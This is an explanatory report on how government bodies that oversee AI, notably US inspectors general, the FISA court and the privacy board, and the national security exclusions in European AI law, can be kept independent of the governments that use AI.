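# Keeping AI oversight bodies credible when governments use AI themselves

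## Why a government that uses AI has trouble overseeing it

Governments run many of the bodies that oversee AI, and they also use AI themselves, in war, intelligence, policing and persuasion. An overseer may therefore answer to the same state that depends on the system it reports on. An overseer is any body that audits, evaluates or investigates AI systems or their use and reports what it finds, whatever its legal form. A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system, usually a government department, an army or an agency.

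In the United States, some of the most secretive parts of the state use AI. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article summarising a book on the subject, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks names the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, the CIA, and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The Department of Defense uses computer vision to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and, ultimately, for potential targets. The article's title refers to one kind of opacity inside another. Classification hides national security decisions from most of the people who might check them. The AI models are also hard to interpret, so users and even programmers generally cannot tell how a system reached its recommendation, and the officials who made the decision cannot fully explain it.

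### The conflict of interest

A department that has built its work around an AI system has reasons to overlook, hide and excuse the system's faults. Staff who use a tool every day gain little by looking for errors in it, since finding one may mean losing the tool in the middle of an operation and may cast doubt on decisions they have already made. Publishing a known fault embarrasses whoever bought the system, may invite lawsuits, and may show an enemy where to strike. Because fear of helping an enemy is a legitimate reason for secrecy, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a department is hiding a fault for security or to protect itself.

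Deeks argues that national security officials have the same biases as everyone else, that secrecy can make those biases worse by encouraging sloppiness and groupthink, and that people with other missions and ambitions, if given access, help to correct them. The argument does not depend on bad faith, and Deeks accuses nobody of ill intent or incompetence.

Excusing a fault is subtler, because a government can loosen the standard without changing the finding. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished measuring a risk, which is a job for experts, from deciding how much of it to accept, which in a democracy is up to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000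 people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people already tolerate. Governments have agreed on no such figure for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, in its absence, talk of an arms race with China has led to laxer thresholds than those defence systems have long had to meet.

They mainly criticise AI companies and AI safety organisations, and they think the arms race itself rests on poor evidence. Many people in Washington would disagree about the arms race, but the point about thresholds doesn't depend on that claim. If a government in a hurry also decides how safe a system must be, an overseer can measure everything correctly and still approve a system that a legislature would have rejected.

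The conflict can even arise within a single job. All the major US national security agencies have appointed chief AI officers, who must promote AI within the agency and also make sure that the tools are well tested and protect people's rights. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, considers splitting the job in two but warns that overseers cut off from operations are easy to sideline. Legislatures can be conflicted too. Patel reports Deeks's worry that Congress may have little interest in oversight while both parties regard AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China.

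### What an overseer needs from the deployer

An evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually before release. The evaluator needs access to the model, in the version and with the settings that the deployer will use, early enough for a bad result to affect the launch. For a military or intelligence system, the evaluator also needs realistic tasks, which tend to be secret. Testing the public version of a model may miss changes an agency has made by training it further or removing its safeguards.

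An audit examines whether an organisation and its systems meet stated rules. To audit a government's use of AI, the overseer needs records of purchase, approval, training data and use, and staff who will answer questions. Even insiders may be unable to get these records. Patel, following Deeks, expects the government's own lawyers to struggle to trace the data behind national security systems, especially when private contractors train them. The auditor also needs rules specific enough to tell when someone has broken them. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Patel objects that it gives no guidance on what "appropriate" means or who defines it. An auditor could hardly find anyone in breach of a requirement worded this way.

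Incident reporting is a duty or channel for recording harmful failures, investigating them and passing on the findings. It depends on the deployer more than other forms of oversight do, because the deployer has to notice that something went wrong, recognise AI as a possible cause, keep the logs and send the report. Deeks gives examples in which members of Congress may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had or what part it played in collateral damage, and so may not know which incidents to ask about. Existing duties to notify Congress, such as those for covert action, are designed for discrete events. Patel points out that a battlefield command system may run around the clock, so somebody must first decide which of its many outputs to report. If the deployer makes that choice, it also controls how bad its own record looks.

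### Six parts of independence

Independence is an overseer's protection from the deployer. A government can take away any one part of it and leave the rest in place.

| Part | What it protects | How a government can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Someone other than the deployer chooses the overseer's head | Leave the post empty, or fill it with a loyal official |
| Removal | The head keeps the post after an unwelcome finding | Dismiss the head, or abolish the post |
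| Budget | The overseer has money and staff that the deployer does not control | Cut the funds, or freeze hiring |
| Access | The overseer can see systems, records and staff, classified ones included | Refuse clearances, or delay requests until the answer no longer matters |
| Publication control | The overseer decides whether, when and in what form findings appear | Classify the findings, or demand sign-off before release |
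| Binding power | The overseer can stop, change or forbid a use | Turn its orders into advice, or grant waivers |

Several of these moves need no change in the law. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 gave major AI duties to the privacy and civil liberties offices inside US security agencies. According to Patel, those offices have historically lacked the access and resources for their role, and by July 2025 the administration was making sweeping cuts to oversight staff and budgets. An instruction to stop publishing, such as the one received by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, can take away a body's control over publication without changing the other five parts. US inspectors general, who investigate departments from within, formally have wide access but can only make recommendations.

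Overseers can also trade away parts of their independence for access to information. A Just Security series on AI in US intelligence agencies proposes that the agencies talk to congressional committees about AI projects earlier and more informally. This would be useful because the president can withhold some information from Congress until the executive branch has made a final decision. In return, the committees would not use what they heard to reprimand the agencies later, and would judge projects by more flexible measures than cost and schedule. The case for this is reasonable, since AI development is iterative, some failure is normal, and committees that gather too much detail can end up not knowing whether a programme is sound. But the committees' strongest power is their control of funding, and the article concedes that flexible measures would make them less certain in using it. The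 agencies could also end the informal access if relations with the committees became less friendly.

### Classification and clearance

Access and publication conflict most when the material is secret. Classification is a formal decision that disclosing a piece of information would damage national security. Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, set three American levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to how much damage disclosure could do. A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see material up to a given level. To see a particular file, the person must also need the information for their job, and the most sensitive programmes keep their own lists of who may have access.

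The same order forbade officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. This rule is weak because the agency that made the error usually makes the first decision about whether to classify the information, and anyone who might challenge that decision needs a clearance to know about it.

An overseer with a security clearance accepts a duty of secrecy and can be prosecuted for breaking it. Such an overseer might read everything about a targeting system and conclude that it is unsafe, but be allowed to tell only the department's leadership and a few cleared legislators. A university laboratory or a newspaper can publish what it likes, but it has to work from leaks, purchasing records and tests on public versions of a model.

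Deeks hopes that allied governments and technology companies, which know things the public doesn't, will supply some of the missing pressure. Patel doubts that the companies will, because they have pushed loudly for AI in national security and warned against regulation. Patel puts more weight on declassification. Congress has required the executive to consider releasing important opinions of the closed court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance. The redacted opinions showed the public how certain long-hidden programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. Patel infers that the government could release more about its AI than people commonly assume. That seems right, but the opinions came out because Congress insisted. The October 2024 memorandum ordered agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, but made no provision for publishing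 the lists.

### What suppression does to a clean report

A reader of a published report needs to know more than whether its authors are competent. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of a serious fault. An overseer who finds 80% of faults and never raises a false alarm examines it, and the published report is clean. How likely is a fault now?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 government AI systems, 200 have a serious fault and 800 are sound. The overseer catches 160 of the faulty systems and misses 40. The conclusions the public can draw depend on what happens to the 160 the overseer catches.

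| Share of bad findings suppressed | Clean reports | Faulty systems among them | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 + 40 = 840 | 40 | 40 ÷ 840 = 4.8% |
| Half | 800 + 40 + 80 = 920 | 120 | 120 ÷ 920 = 13% |
| All | 800 + 40 + 160 = 1,000 | 200 | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |

If a reader initially puts the risk at 20%, an honest clean report lowers that estimate to about 5%. If the government suppresses every bad finding, a clean report leaves the estimate at 20%, however skilled the overseer is.

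This calculation assumes that the starting figure of 20% is right, that suppression is unrelated to anything else the reader can observe, and that each suppressed finding is replaced with a clean report. A government might prefer to publish nothing. If the overseer otherwise always published, readers could infer a fault from the missing report, but secrecy prevents this by providing innocent reasons not to publish. Suppose the government withholds all 160 bad findings and, for unrelated reasons, 30% of the 840 clean findings. Of the 412 systems with no published finding, 172 would have a fault, or 42%. That ought to worry people, but a missing report doesn't prove whether any particular system has a fault.

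In practice, readers have to guess the rate of suppression. Someone who expects half of all bad findings to be suppressed should put the risk at 13% after a clean report, even if the overseer has never suppressed anything. Readers therefore have reason to doubt the clean reports of even an honest overseer if it lacks visible protection, so the formal parts of independence matter even where nobody has interfered.

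Poor access does the same damage as suppression. Suppose an overseer publishes everything but sees so little that it finds only 40% of faults. It misses 120 of the 200, so 120 of its 920 clean reports are wrong, which is again 13%. On these figures, clean reports from a cleared body that has to bury half of its bad findings are exactly as reliable as those from an open body that can detect only half as many faults. But if there are no false alarms, a published fault is real whatever else the government is hiding, and its publication shows that suppression is not total.

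### The national security exclusions

A law could require independent oversight of the state's own AI. Two European legal instruments partly do this, but both exclude national security.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a general law on AI products and their use. *Article 2*, paragraph 3, preserves the member states' powers over national security and exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts systems from outside the EU market whose output is used in the Union only for those purposes. The exemptions apply to any type of organisation, so they cover a contractor's system as well as an army's. The European Parliament and Council revised the Act on 8 July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) but did not change the wording of the main clause.

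The word "exclusively" matters because some systems have both exempt and non-exempt uses. *Recital 24*, one of the numbered statements of reasons that precede the Act's articles, deals with these mixed cases. If a company supplies a system to both police and intelligence agencies, the Act covers the system but exempts the intelligence agencies' national security use of it. If the police borrow a military system, the Act applies and the police must make sure the system complies. If an army adopts a civilian system, the Act does not cover that use. An overseer may therefore know a product thoroughly but have no standing under the Act to ask what the army does with it.

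The other instrument comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 26 of its framework convention on AI requires each party to have oversight mechanisms that act independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The article does not mention publication. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely. The explanatory report adds that the convention still covers dual-use systems when they are used for other purposes, and ordinary law enforcement unless national security is at stake.

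The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government register, lists only one, by the EU in May 2026. The register's latest entry is from June 2026.

The official case for the exclusions starts from the limits of the treaties. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from the Council's remit. *Recital 24* also describes international law as a more suitable framework for rules on lethal force, and cites the "operational needs" of national security work. The concern is presumably that outside inspection might reveal an agency's capabilities, and that procedures meant for commercial products might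 delay an urgent operation. Activities excluded from the convention must still respect human rights treaties, so any interference with rights needs a legal basis and, where those treaties require it, must be necessary and proportionate.

Human rights treaties already allow governments to restrict rights for national security, on conditions, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) concluded while the Council of Europe's AI convention was still in draft that a blanket exemption had no justification. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes the final Article 3(2) as a blanket exemption too. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found from the negotiation documents that protection had weakened during drafting. "Blanket" is a little strong for the national security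 clause, because an intelligence agency must still respect human rights when it uses AI. But its government has no duty under Article 26 to let an independent body with adequate powers check whether it does.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), argues that the AI Act's national security exclusion conflicts with a 2020 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. The court confined the national security exception in EU law to purely governmental activity and held that EU rules apply once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. The Act, however, exempts both public and private bodies. The court also distinguished national security, which concerns grave and present or foreseeable threats, from public security, which concerns general and lasting ones. That distinction is hard to apply when a developer first puts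 a system on the market. Vogiatzoglou reports fears that governments will stretch the definition of national security to cover border management.

Yet Vogiatzoglou expects the exclusion to have less effect than its wording suggests. Few agencies can build AI without industry, suppliers will not want to make separate compliant and exempt versions, and data protection law still applies to much of the personal data involved. This offers some reassurance about the quality of the products but less about their use, since an army or intelligence agency that buys a fully compliant system can still use it for national security outside the Act.

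Governments have also limited where they will discuss national security AI. The parties to the convention will meet periodically to consider how to interpret it and whether to add to it. When the member states' ministers in the Council of the European Union approved the convention on the EU's behalf, they wrote in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the European Commission "should refrain from discussing or taking any position" on national security AI at those meetings.

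## US inspectors general, the watchdogs inside the departments they examine

European AI laws leave oversight of national security to each government, and the United States relies heavily on inspectors general for it. They report both to Congress and to the head of the department they examine. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them, including inspectors at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA. They can see secret systems that almost no other overseer can. But they work for the executive branch, and in January 2025 the president dismissed most of those in the large departments in one evening.

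### How the 1978 Act works

Before 1978, departments' auditors often answered to the officials whose programmes they audited. The Inspector General Act of that year put audit and investigation under one official who runs no programmes. The president nominates 35 of today's inspectors general, including those for all the cabinet departments, and the Senate confirms them. Agency heads choose the other 35. By law, they and the president must ignore party and look for integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigations. Almost all inspectors general serve without a fixed term.

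An inspector works under the "general supervision" of the department's head, but neither the head nor the deputy may "prevent or prohibit" an audit, an investigation or a subpoena, according to the copy of the statute in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 4*. Inspectors can also read the department's records directly, put witnesses under oath, hire their own staff and take complaints from employees in confidence.

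Inspectors general can only recommend changes, so their influence depends on reporting. Twice a year, the inspector sends the department's head a report that includes the recommendations the department has not carried out. By law, the head must pass it to Congress unaltered within 30 days, with any comments, and make it public within 60 days. The inspector reports "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to the head immediately, and the head must forward that report, known as a seven-day letter, to Congress within seven days.

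The president's budget must also show the amount the inspector general originally requested beside the amount the president proposes, so that members of Congress can see any cut. These safeguards depend on someone in Congress reading the documents and caring about what is in them.

### The exceptions for defence and intelligence

Congress gave the Defense Department an inspector general under the Act only in 1982, and attached an exception. The Secretary of Defense may stop an audit, investigation or subpoena if the Secretary judges this necessary to protect national security. The power covers work that needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, certain criminal investigations related to national security, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell the relevant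 committees of Congress, and the Secretary has another 30 to give them reasons.

That list would cover almost any AI system used for targeting or surveillance. As a safeguard, the Secretary cannot use the power without Congress finding out, although the public may never hear of it.

The intelligence agencies got statutory inspectors later. A 1989 law made the CIA's inspector a presidential appointee and gave the CIA director a similar veto. The director must explain any use of it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Congress created an inspector for the whole intelligence community in 2010, and in 2014 it made the NSA's inspector, previously appointed by the agency, a presidential appointee. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, still chooses that agency's inspector, though the Pentagon's inspector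 can examine the agency too.

The law requires most inspectors general to post their audits and evaluations online within three days of delivering them, but it exempts the inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community from this duty. It does not expressly require those two to publish even their semiannual reports. They must, however, certify to Congress whether they had full and direct access to the information they needed.

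### The CIA interrogation review

The CIA's detention and interrogation programme, set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, was a hard test of this model. In January 2003 the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, opened a review after a senior CIA official passed on allegations that officers had used unauthorised techniques on a prisoner. Helgerson's staff read cables and logs, interviewed more than a hundred people and travelled abroad to watch videotapes of interrogations. They counted 83 applications of the waterboard to one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, and concluded that the interrogators' method differed from the one Justice Department lawyers had approved. They also found that an officer had threatened another prisoner with a handgun and a power drill.

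An outsider probably could not have done this work. CIA officials destroyed the tapes in November 2005, so the inspector's account is one of the few independent records of what was on them.

Helgerson finished the review in May 2004. The government released a copy in 2008 with most of the text blacked out, and a much fuller one in August 2009, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and a change of president. The public waited more than five years for findings that the CIA's leadership had from the start. In 2007, while Helgerson was still in office, the CIA director ordered an internal inquiry into the work of the inspector general's staff.

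Shirin Sinnar, a legal scholar, found a similar pattern in a 2013 study of inspectors general and national security. The best reviews after 2001 exposed secret practices and identified violations of law that no court had examined. But quality varied widely between offices, and even strong reviews seldom brought redress to victims or consequences for senior officials.

### The dismissals of January 2025

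A president may dismiss an inspector general, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice. Congress tightened the rule in 2022, partly because of President Trump's removal of Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community. Atkinson had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. In April 2020 Trump gave notice of Atkinson's removal and immediately put him on leave, so Atkinson could not do his job during the notice period. The 2022 law limited the use of leave and required the president to give a "substantive rationale" for each removal, with detailed and case-specific reasons.

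On 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received no notice. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 dismissals, while the judge who later heard the case counted 17. According to *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025), Justice and Homeland Security were the only cabinet departments whose inspectors general kept their posts. Trump told reporters that some people thought some of the inspectors general were unfair or were not doing their job, and he called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do."

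Eight of the inspectors sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but declined to reinstate anyone (Government Executive, 2025). An injunction requires irreparable harm, which money or another legal remedy cannot later put right. Reyes reasoned that the president could send Congress the required 30 days' notice and dismiss the inspectors again, so they had lost at most those 30 days, and their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025).

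Reyes put off deciding on other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in that case, upholding the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* showed no appeal by 20 July 2026. That day, Reyes set an August timetable for both sides to prepare motions for summary judgment, which would let the court decide the remaining claims without a trial.

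The reasoning on reinstatement is hard to fault on its own terms, and it shows how little courts could do to enforce the notice rule. The rule was meant to make the president state reasons in advance and give Congress a month to object, not to give inspectors tenure. A president who skips the notice avoids both. A judge cannot recreate that month afterwards, and only Congress could have imposed consequences for the omission.

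The administration also put pressure on every inspector at once. The inspectors share a joint council, which trains their staff, investigates misconduct by inspectors and runs oversight.gov, the website that collects their reports. In September 2025 the White House budget office decided not to release money that Congress had appropriated for the council, which then shut down for more than a month. The website went offline, along with several inspectors' own sites and the online forms for reporting fraud and abuse. The money arrived in November, after two senior Republican senators wrote to the budget office. A House Republican bill reported in July 2026 would abolish the council.

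### The inspectors' position in late 2026

Inspector general offices still exist, but the average one in a cabinet department lost 10% of its staff in the administration's first year, according to *Weakening the watchdogs*, an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. The administration expects these offices to lose a further 9% of their staff. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 would give them 12% less on average than in 2024, and some nearly 30% less.

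Output has also fallen. Cabinet inspectors issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to Partnership figures cited in NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the Partnership revised its analysis in August 2026 to allow for government shutdowns, which had delayed some reports, and to correct one department's audit figures. The revised version, *Oversight diminished* (2026), still concluded that both audits and investigations were down.

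Smaller offices would produce fewer reports even if no one were burying findings. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a research group, noted that in the administration's first nine months, few inspectors had published investigations into alleged misconduct by the administration itself. It suggested that fear of retribution might be one cause. This was weak evidence at the time, because serious investigations often take longer than nine months, but it fits later accounts from inside the offices. Eleven current and former staff members told NOTUS that new inspectors had promoted the president and his appointees in ways that violated the inspectors' legal independence. The Congressional Research Service also notes reports of political appointees in management posts below the inspector, a marked break with earlier practice.

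Several offices, including the State Department's, have no confirmed head. People disagree about how much this matters. Acting inspectors have the same legal powers as confirmed ones and are usually career auditors, but those who hope for the permanent job have a reason not to annoy the people who decide who gets it.

### What inspectors have reported about AI

In May 2019 Atkinson, then inspector general of the intelligence community, wrote that agencies planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for national security but showed little sign of making its oversight a priority. Strout, a defence journalist, reported Atkinson's warning that this imbalance could lead to an "accountability deficit". Federal Times reported that by November Atkinson's office had only begun to list the agencies' existing and planned AI projects and to look for courses to teach its staff about data and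 AI.

The first major inspection took 26 months from first announcement to report. Inspectors announced an evaluation of AI at the NSA in August 2020, ended it in July 2021, and restarted it the next month as a joint project of the NSA's inspector general and the Pentagon's. They wanted to know whether the NSA was following official guidance as it built AI into signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of communications and other electronic signals. They issued the report in October 2022, six weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

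The full report is classified, though the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (OIG) page for the *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points to a copy in a reading room for documents released under freedom-of-information law. The NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) gives a short public summary. The inspectors told the NSA to improve its inventory of AI capabilities and its rules for documenting AI tools. They also criticised the reporting to Congress by the Pentagon's AI centre of the time. The inventory matters because an overseer without a reliable one cannot know which tools to test. The semiannual report also states that the NSA neither refused nor delayed access to records during the six months it covers, so the inspectors seem to have had the access the law promises on this occasion.

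In November 2024 Storch, by then the Pentagon's inspector general, published an evaluation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI. The office was late with its AI policy and its plan for implementing the department's AI strategy, so other parts of the department were unsure what it was responsible for, and its role had become confused with that of the chief information officer. In response, the department supplied a newly approved plan and promised to revise its guidance, according to the Department of Defense OIG's press release for *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024). Storch called the report a first step and expected more work on AI. The president dismissed him about two months later, though nothing on record connects the dismissal with AI.

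The work did continue. In February 2026 the Pentagon's inspector completed a joint evaluation of how the geospatial agency had integrated Maven, a military programme that uses AI to pick out objects in imagery. In May the office published an evaluation of the department's plan for reducing civilian harm, a sensitive subject during a war, as a list from the Department of War OIG (2026) shows. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

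| Date of report | Subject | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI in the NSA's signals intelligence | A summary, and a copy in a reading room |
| August 2023 | Defence intelligence agencies' use of language technology | The title of a classified report |
| November 2024 | The Pentagon's chief AI office | The findings and recommendations |
| February 2026 | Maven at the geospatial agency | The title of a classified report, and the fact that it made one recommendation |

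The more closely a report deals with operations, the less of it the public sees. The public entry for the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* lists one open recommendation, and its text reads "Report is Classified." The report is dated 10 February 2026, 18 days before the war with Iran began. Cleared members of Congress may know what the inspectors wanted changed, but the public cannot tell whether the department changed it before the war began.

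Follow-up is slow even when findings are public. On 29 June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began a review of recommendations still open from five earlier reports (Department of War OIG, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026). The five include the Maven report and a 19-month-old report on the chief AI office. Understaffing may be part of the reason. Congress's audit body found that the department's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

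The inspectors' public findings on AI cover inventories, plans, policies and who is in charge. None includes an error rate for a system or an account of what happened when analysts relied on a wrong output. Governance audits are useful, and auditors and lawyers are well suited to them. But finding out whether a model misidentifies buildings takes people who can test models, and offices that are losing staff will struggle to hire them.

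### Access and the threat of removal

The argument against relying on inspectors general is that the president controls the departments that use AI and can also dismiss the people who inspect them. Since January 2025, every inspector has known that a president can do this without notice, without real reasons and, so far, without any penalty from a court. Even an inspector who is not a coward may respond by choosing a safer subject for the next audit.

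Defenders of the inspector general model can point to the CIA review. Helgerson's staff saw the tapes because they worked inside the agency, with clearances and a legal right to its records. A fully independent body without that access would have had to wait for a leak, which might have come only after the tapes were destroyed.

Both points are right, but they conflict less than they seem to. Inspectors get their access from the statute and their clearance, and neither requires that the president be able to dismiss them at will. The Postal Service's inspector general also works inside the organisation, but serves a seven-year term and can be removed only for a cause such as neglect of duty, with the written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors. Critics reply that such protection would also shelter incompetent inspectors, which is a fair worry about an official with subpoena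 power. The larger obstacle may now be constitutional. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear how far the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision limits Congress's power over the removal of inspectors.

As long as inspectors general can be removed, a critical report is strong evidence, because the inspector had a strong reason to leave the criticism out. A report that finds no problems is much weaker evidence than it was before 2025, because readers may suspect that criticism was suppressed.

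## Secret surveillance in the United States: a closed court and an independent board

Congress created a secret court, whose judges the president cannot dismiss, and a small board of privacy experts to oversee electronic surveillance. Both are more independent of the agencies than inspectors general are, and both can read classified material. The court still operates, but the board lost three of its four members in January 2025.

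### What Congress built after the Church Committee

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of international telegrams for 30 years, and that the FBI had spied on civil rights leaders and tried to discredit them, both without a judge's approval.

Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees, the Senate's in 1976 and the House's in 1977. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Chief Justice picks the court's 11 judges from sitting federal trial judges, for terms of up to seven years. They meet in secret and usually hear only the government's lawyers, much as a judge does when the police ask for a search warrant. But a search warrant often leads to a trial, where the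 defence can challenge it, while most people under foreign intelligence surveillance never learn that they were watched.

At first the court considered one target at a time. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies compel American technology companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. The agencies had more than 290,000 such targets in 2024. Once a year, the court approves the rules on whom the agencies may target, how long they may keep what they collect and when they may search it. Because targets also write to Americans, the database contains many Americans' messages, and the FBI can search it for an American by name without a warrant.

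### How a compliance failure reaches the court and the public

Suppose an FBI analyst searches the Section 702 database for a local politician, with no good reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The system logs the search and the analyst's written reason for it. Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division visit FBI offices, review samples of these logs and question the analysts. The division does not run the surveillance, but it represents the government before the court.

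If the lawyers conclude that the search broke the rules, the government must immediately tell the court what happened, what it has corrected and what it will do with any information it should not have. The division also sends the court a compliance report every quarter, and Congress gets an assessment twice a year.

The judge can then demand written answers, hold a hearing or order the agency to delete data. The agencies have reason to comply because they need the court's approval again each year. If the judge finds that the rules, as the agencies apply them, violate the statute or the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, the judge can withhold approval until the agencies fix them.

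Since 2015 the law has required the Director of National Intelligence to review the court's significant opinions and release as much of them as possible, and in 2024 Congress added a 180-day deadline. The intelligence agencies still propose what to black out, so the government has a large say in how much of a ruling against it the public can read.

### Three failures

From May 2006 the court let the NSA collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. This programme rested on a different law, Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The court's main condition was that analysts search the records only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. At a briefing in January 2009, Justice Department lawyers noticed that the NSA was also comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of 17,835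 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard. The NSA had misdescribed the list to the court for more than two years. It explained that nobody at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that the NSA had broken the privacy rules so often that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". For some months he made the agency ask the court before each search.

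In May 2011 the government told the court that the NSA's collection from the internet's main cables, under Section 702, was picking up bundles that included messages with no connection to a target. After questions from Judge John Bates, the agency examined a sample of about 50,000 bundles and other messages. From this, Bates calculated that the NSA might be acquiring as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year. In October 2011 he ruled that the rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Constitution. He also criticised the government for what he wrote was the third time in under three years that it had admitted to a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major programme.

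The FBI's faults were simpler and far more numerous. In April 2022 the court recorded more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and 133 people arrested around the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. The bureau had already tightened its system in mid-2021, when it began requiring analysts to opt in before a search would cover Section 702 data and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches. By the government's count, the FBI's searches for Americans fell from about three million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in the year to November 2023.

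| Failure | Who caught it | Court ruling | Public release | Public's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alert list | Justice Department lawyers | March 2009 | September 2013 | 4½ years |
| Domestic messages from internet cables | The NSA and the Justice Department | October 2011 | August 2013 | 22 months |
| FBI searches | Justice Department lawyers | April 2022 | May 2023 | 13 months |

The government released the first two rulings after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked NSA documents in June 2013. A digital rights group was suing for the rulings at the time. The intelligence committees had known about the phone records programme for years. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned in May 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. The government released the third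 ruling under the 2015 law, without a leak.

### The board and the value of phone records

The surveillance court examines whether a programme is lawful and whether the agencies follow its rules, but not whether the programme achieves anything. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board answered that question in 2014.

The first version of the board failed. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 had recommended creating a board, and in 2004 Congress placed it inside the president's office, with members whom the president could remove at will. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report and cut a passage on anti-terrorism programmes that might intrude on civil liberties. One member,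 Lanny Davis, resigned over the edits and later told Congress that "it simply was not possible to have independent oversight" while the White House treated the members as staff.

In August 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency. All five members would need Senate confirmation and serve six-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. Congress deleted the language about serving at the president's pleasure and under the president's supervision, but it did not require the president to have a reason for removing a member. It also denied the board subpoena power, so the board has to ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. If the Attorney General refuses, two congressional committees must be told. Members can read classified files, and they must publish as much of their work as secrecy law allows.

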